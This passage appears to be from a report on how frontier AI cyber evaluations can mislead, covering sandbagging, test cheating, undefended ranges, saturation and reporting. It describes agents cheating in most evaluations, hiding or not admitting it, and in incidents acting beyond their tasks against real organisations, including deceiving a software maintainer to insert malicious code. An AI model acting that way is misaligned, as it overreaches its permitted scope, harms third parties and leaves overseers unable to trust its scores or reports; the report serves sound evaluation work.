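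AISI has tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, but none of the results shows how much, if at all, sandbagging has lowered a published cyber score. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. But METR notes that if a later model showed much less bad behaviour, it might be better behaved or just better at avoiding detection.

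### Scoring by breaking the rules

Agents can also pass a test without doing the work it is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. In AISI's cyber tests, cheating included looking for solutions online and attacking systems outside the task.

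All five models that AISI examined tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart: GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. GPT-5.4's rate has a margin of error of about three points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat.

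A language model searched the records for these attempts. It may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as minimums. The rates include attempts that failed, so a rate of 14% doesn't mean that 14% of a model's score is false. AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing results about what a model can do. As far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has affected those results, but a review can't completely rule it out, especially as models get better at finding shortcuts that reviewers don't expect.

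Asking the models is not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently admit to their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the attempts either. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of cases, and Sol's reasoning gave no sign of it in 40%.

An evaluator who finds cheating has to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 succeed honestly, 10 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 67% if those ten attempts are left out. Each choice has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can make the score too low, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out mostly removes tasks on which agents tend to cheat.

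The choice matters far more for a time horizon, because a few long tasks largely determine where the fitted curve falls. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its usual harness. Its estimates of the length of software task that Sol completes half the time were:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
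| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Excluding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of comparable models.

Cheating may have affected older scores too. CAISI, the American institute, also found agents cheating and built a tool to search the records of its past tests for more cases.

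### Targets that are easier than real ones

A test score can be accurate and still overstate what a model could do elsewhere. For example, many simulated networks, including the ranges AISI was using in July 2026, have no defenders.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, had an AI agent attack simulated networks, first alone and then against another AI agent that secured the computers and watched for intruders. The attacker reached between 41% and 100% of its goals without a defender, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% with one. These results don't cover exactly the same networks, but the attacker's success also fell on individual networks. On a network of six computers and another of 30, the best defence reduced it from 100% to zero.

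Several of the authors work for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges, so independent replication would be valuable. The defender also had a large advantage in some set-ups, including full control of every computer. Still, the results show that a score from an undefended network can't be assumed to hold on a defended one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that people without security training can now use agents to solve hacking-contest puzzles that were very hard for them with the chatbots of August 2025. But such puzzles measure only how much AI helps attackers, and it may be helping defenders at the same time.

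Hints in the task also raise scores. In Wijayadi and colleagues' test, giving Codex the repaired version of a program raised the number of flaws it triggered from 11 to 18 out of 20. Telling the agent whether its answer is correct is a less obvious hint. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues' larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and one correct answer was enough.

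Agents in the AISI cyber tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed always received feedback on whether they had succeeded. That is realistic for breaking into a computer, since an attacker can usually tell whether the attack worked. It is less realistic for working out the rules of an undocumented language, where nobody may be able to confirm the answer. Even knowing that there is a hidden text to find helps the agent, because it then knows that a solution exists.

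Human task times are another source of error, because many of those that AISI uses are estimates, which could be too high or too low. If people needed half the estimated time for every task, a four-hour horizon would be a two-hour one. The growth rate would stay the same, because every model's horizon would change by the same proportion. But if the estimates are further off for long tasks, for which AISI has few timings, the growth rate is wrong too.

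### Agents that reached real systems

Several incidents in 2026 seem to point the other way, since agents in tests took action against real organisations:

- AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber test in July. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who rejected it.
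- OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cyber test in July. The Decoder describes the attack as an attempt to get a benchmark's solution, but METR's later investigation concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.
- Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

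The breaches show that models can get into at least some real systems, so their skills are not limited to simulations. The AISI case is weaker evidence of ability, because the most serious attempts failed and AISI found no resulting harm. It mainly shows how persistently an agent may pursue a goal. We can't calculate a success rate from these incidents, because nobody selected the targets as a sample or counted the ones the agents failed to enter.

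These incidents also reveal faults in the tests. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules, but in others an agent went beyond its task even with correct instructions. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access, so the agents did not break out of their sandbox by going online. AISI's general security monitoring detected the problem only afterwards.

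One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. This meant the runs were not independent, but pass@k and most margins of error assume independent runs. For the same reason, 10 runs out of 122 is a poor estimate of how often this would happen again. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from one model, Mythos 5.

AISI is now restricting internet access and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. These changes make the tests safer, but scores from before and after them may not be comparable if agents used the internet for legitimate help. AISI has also moved some of this research into simulations. In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

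A planned test on a real system can give better evidence of ability than an accident. In July, AISI's engineers used several models to look for weaknesses in the institute's own research platform. AISI reports that every model found something worth fixing. Exploiting one of the weaknesses took five steps, and a routine review would probably have missed it. The test covered only one organisation's platform, but nobody had planted the weakness for the test.

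### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite figures showing that success rates on one group of hacking-contest benchmarks rose from 6% to over 75% in 20 months. On Cybench, another hacking-contest benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 93% of first attempts.

Saturation makes strong models look more alike than they are. If one model fails 2% of the time and another 0.2%, they score 98% and 99.8%, although the first fails ten times as often. In 350 runs, one would expect seven failures from the first model and about one from the second, which is too few to compare them reliably.

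AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task partly because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. With the limit, AISI underestimates these models' time horizons but can compare them with those of older models.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose networks with AI defenders as a lasting solution, because better models would improve both sides. However, scores on such a test can't be compared directly from year to year, because a drop in attackers' success could mean that the attackers got worse or that the defenders got better. An evaluator could keep the same defender, but attackers might then learn to beat it every time.

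### Private and public tests

Models can't have trained on unpublished tasks, and agents can't look up their solutions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents retrieve published solutions during tests. Keeping tasks private also prevents misuse, which is why AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. Novelty alone doesn't make a task hard, though. In SRE-Bench's comparison of file compressors, a small new program was as easy as a modified public one.

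Outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes, so some might never be found. Because Sharma and Chopra published their problems and their list of examples, anyone can see that some of the Whitespace examples mistakenly appear among the test problems.

An outside evaluator can check a developer's claims without publishing the tasks, but its independence may have limits. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

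A test can also have a public part and a private part, as is planned for EsoLang-Bench. If a model did much worse on the private part, and the two parts were equally difficult, contamination would be a likely explanation.

### What a report should state

AISI's full statement of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute time horizon names the model, the token limit, the success rate and the type of task in one sentence. To interpret a score properly, a reader also needs to know:

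- which version of the model ran, at what reasoning setting, and with which safeguards
- the limits on steps, time and money, and whether the score was still rising when the agent reached them
- the harness, its tools and any internet access
- what the agent knew about the target, and whether it learned that an answer was right or wrong
- the number of tasks and attempts, and how the evaluator chose the attempt that counted
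- how many runs ended in a refusal or a technical fault, and how these affected the score
- who looked for cheating, and how they scored it
- which defences the target had
- whether human times are measurements or estimates
- whether the tasks are public, who ran the test, and who could veto its publication
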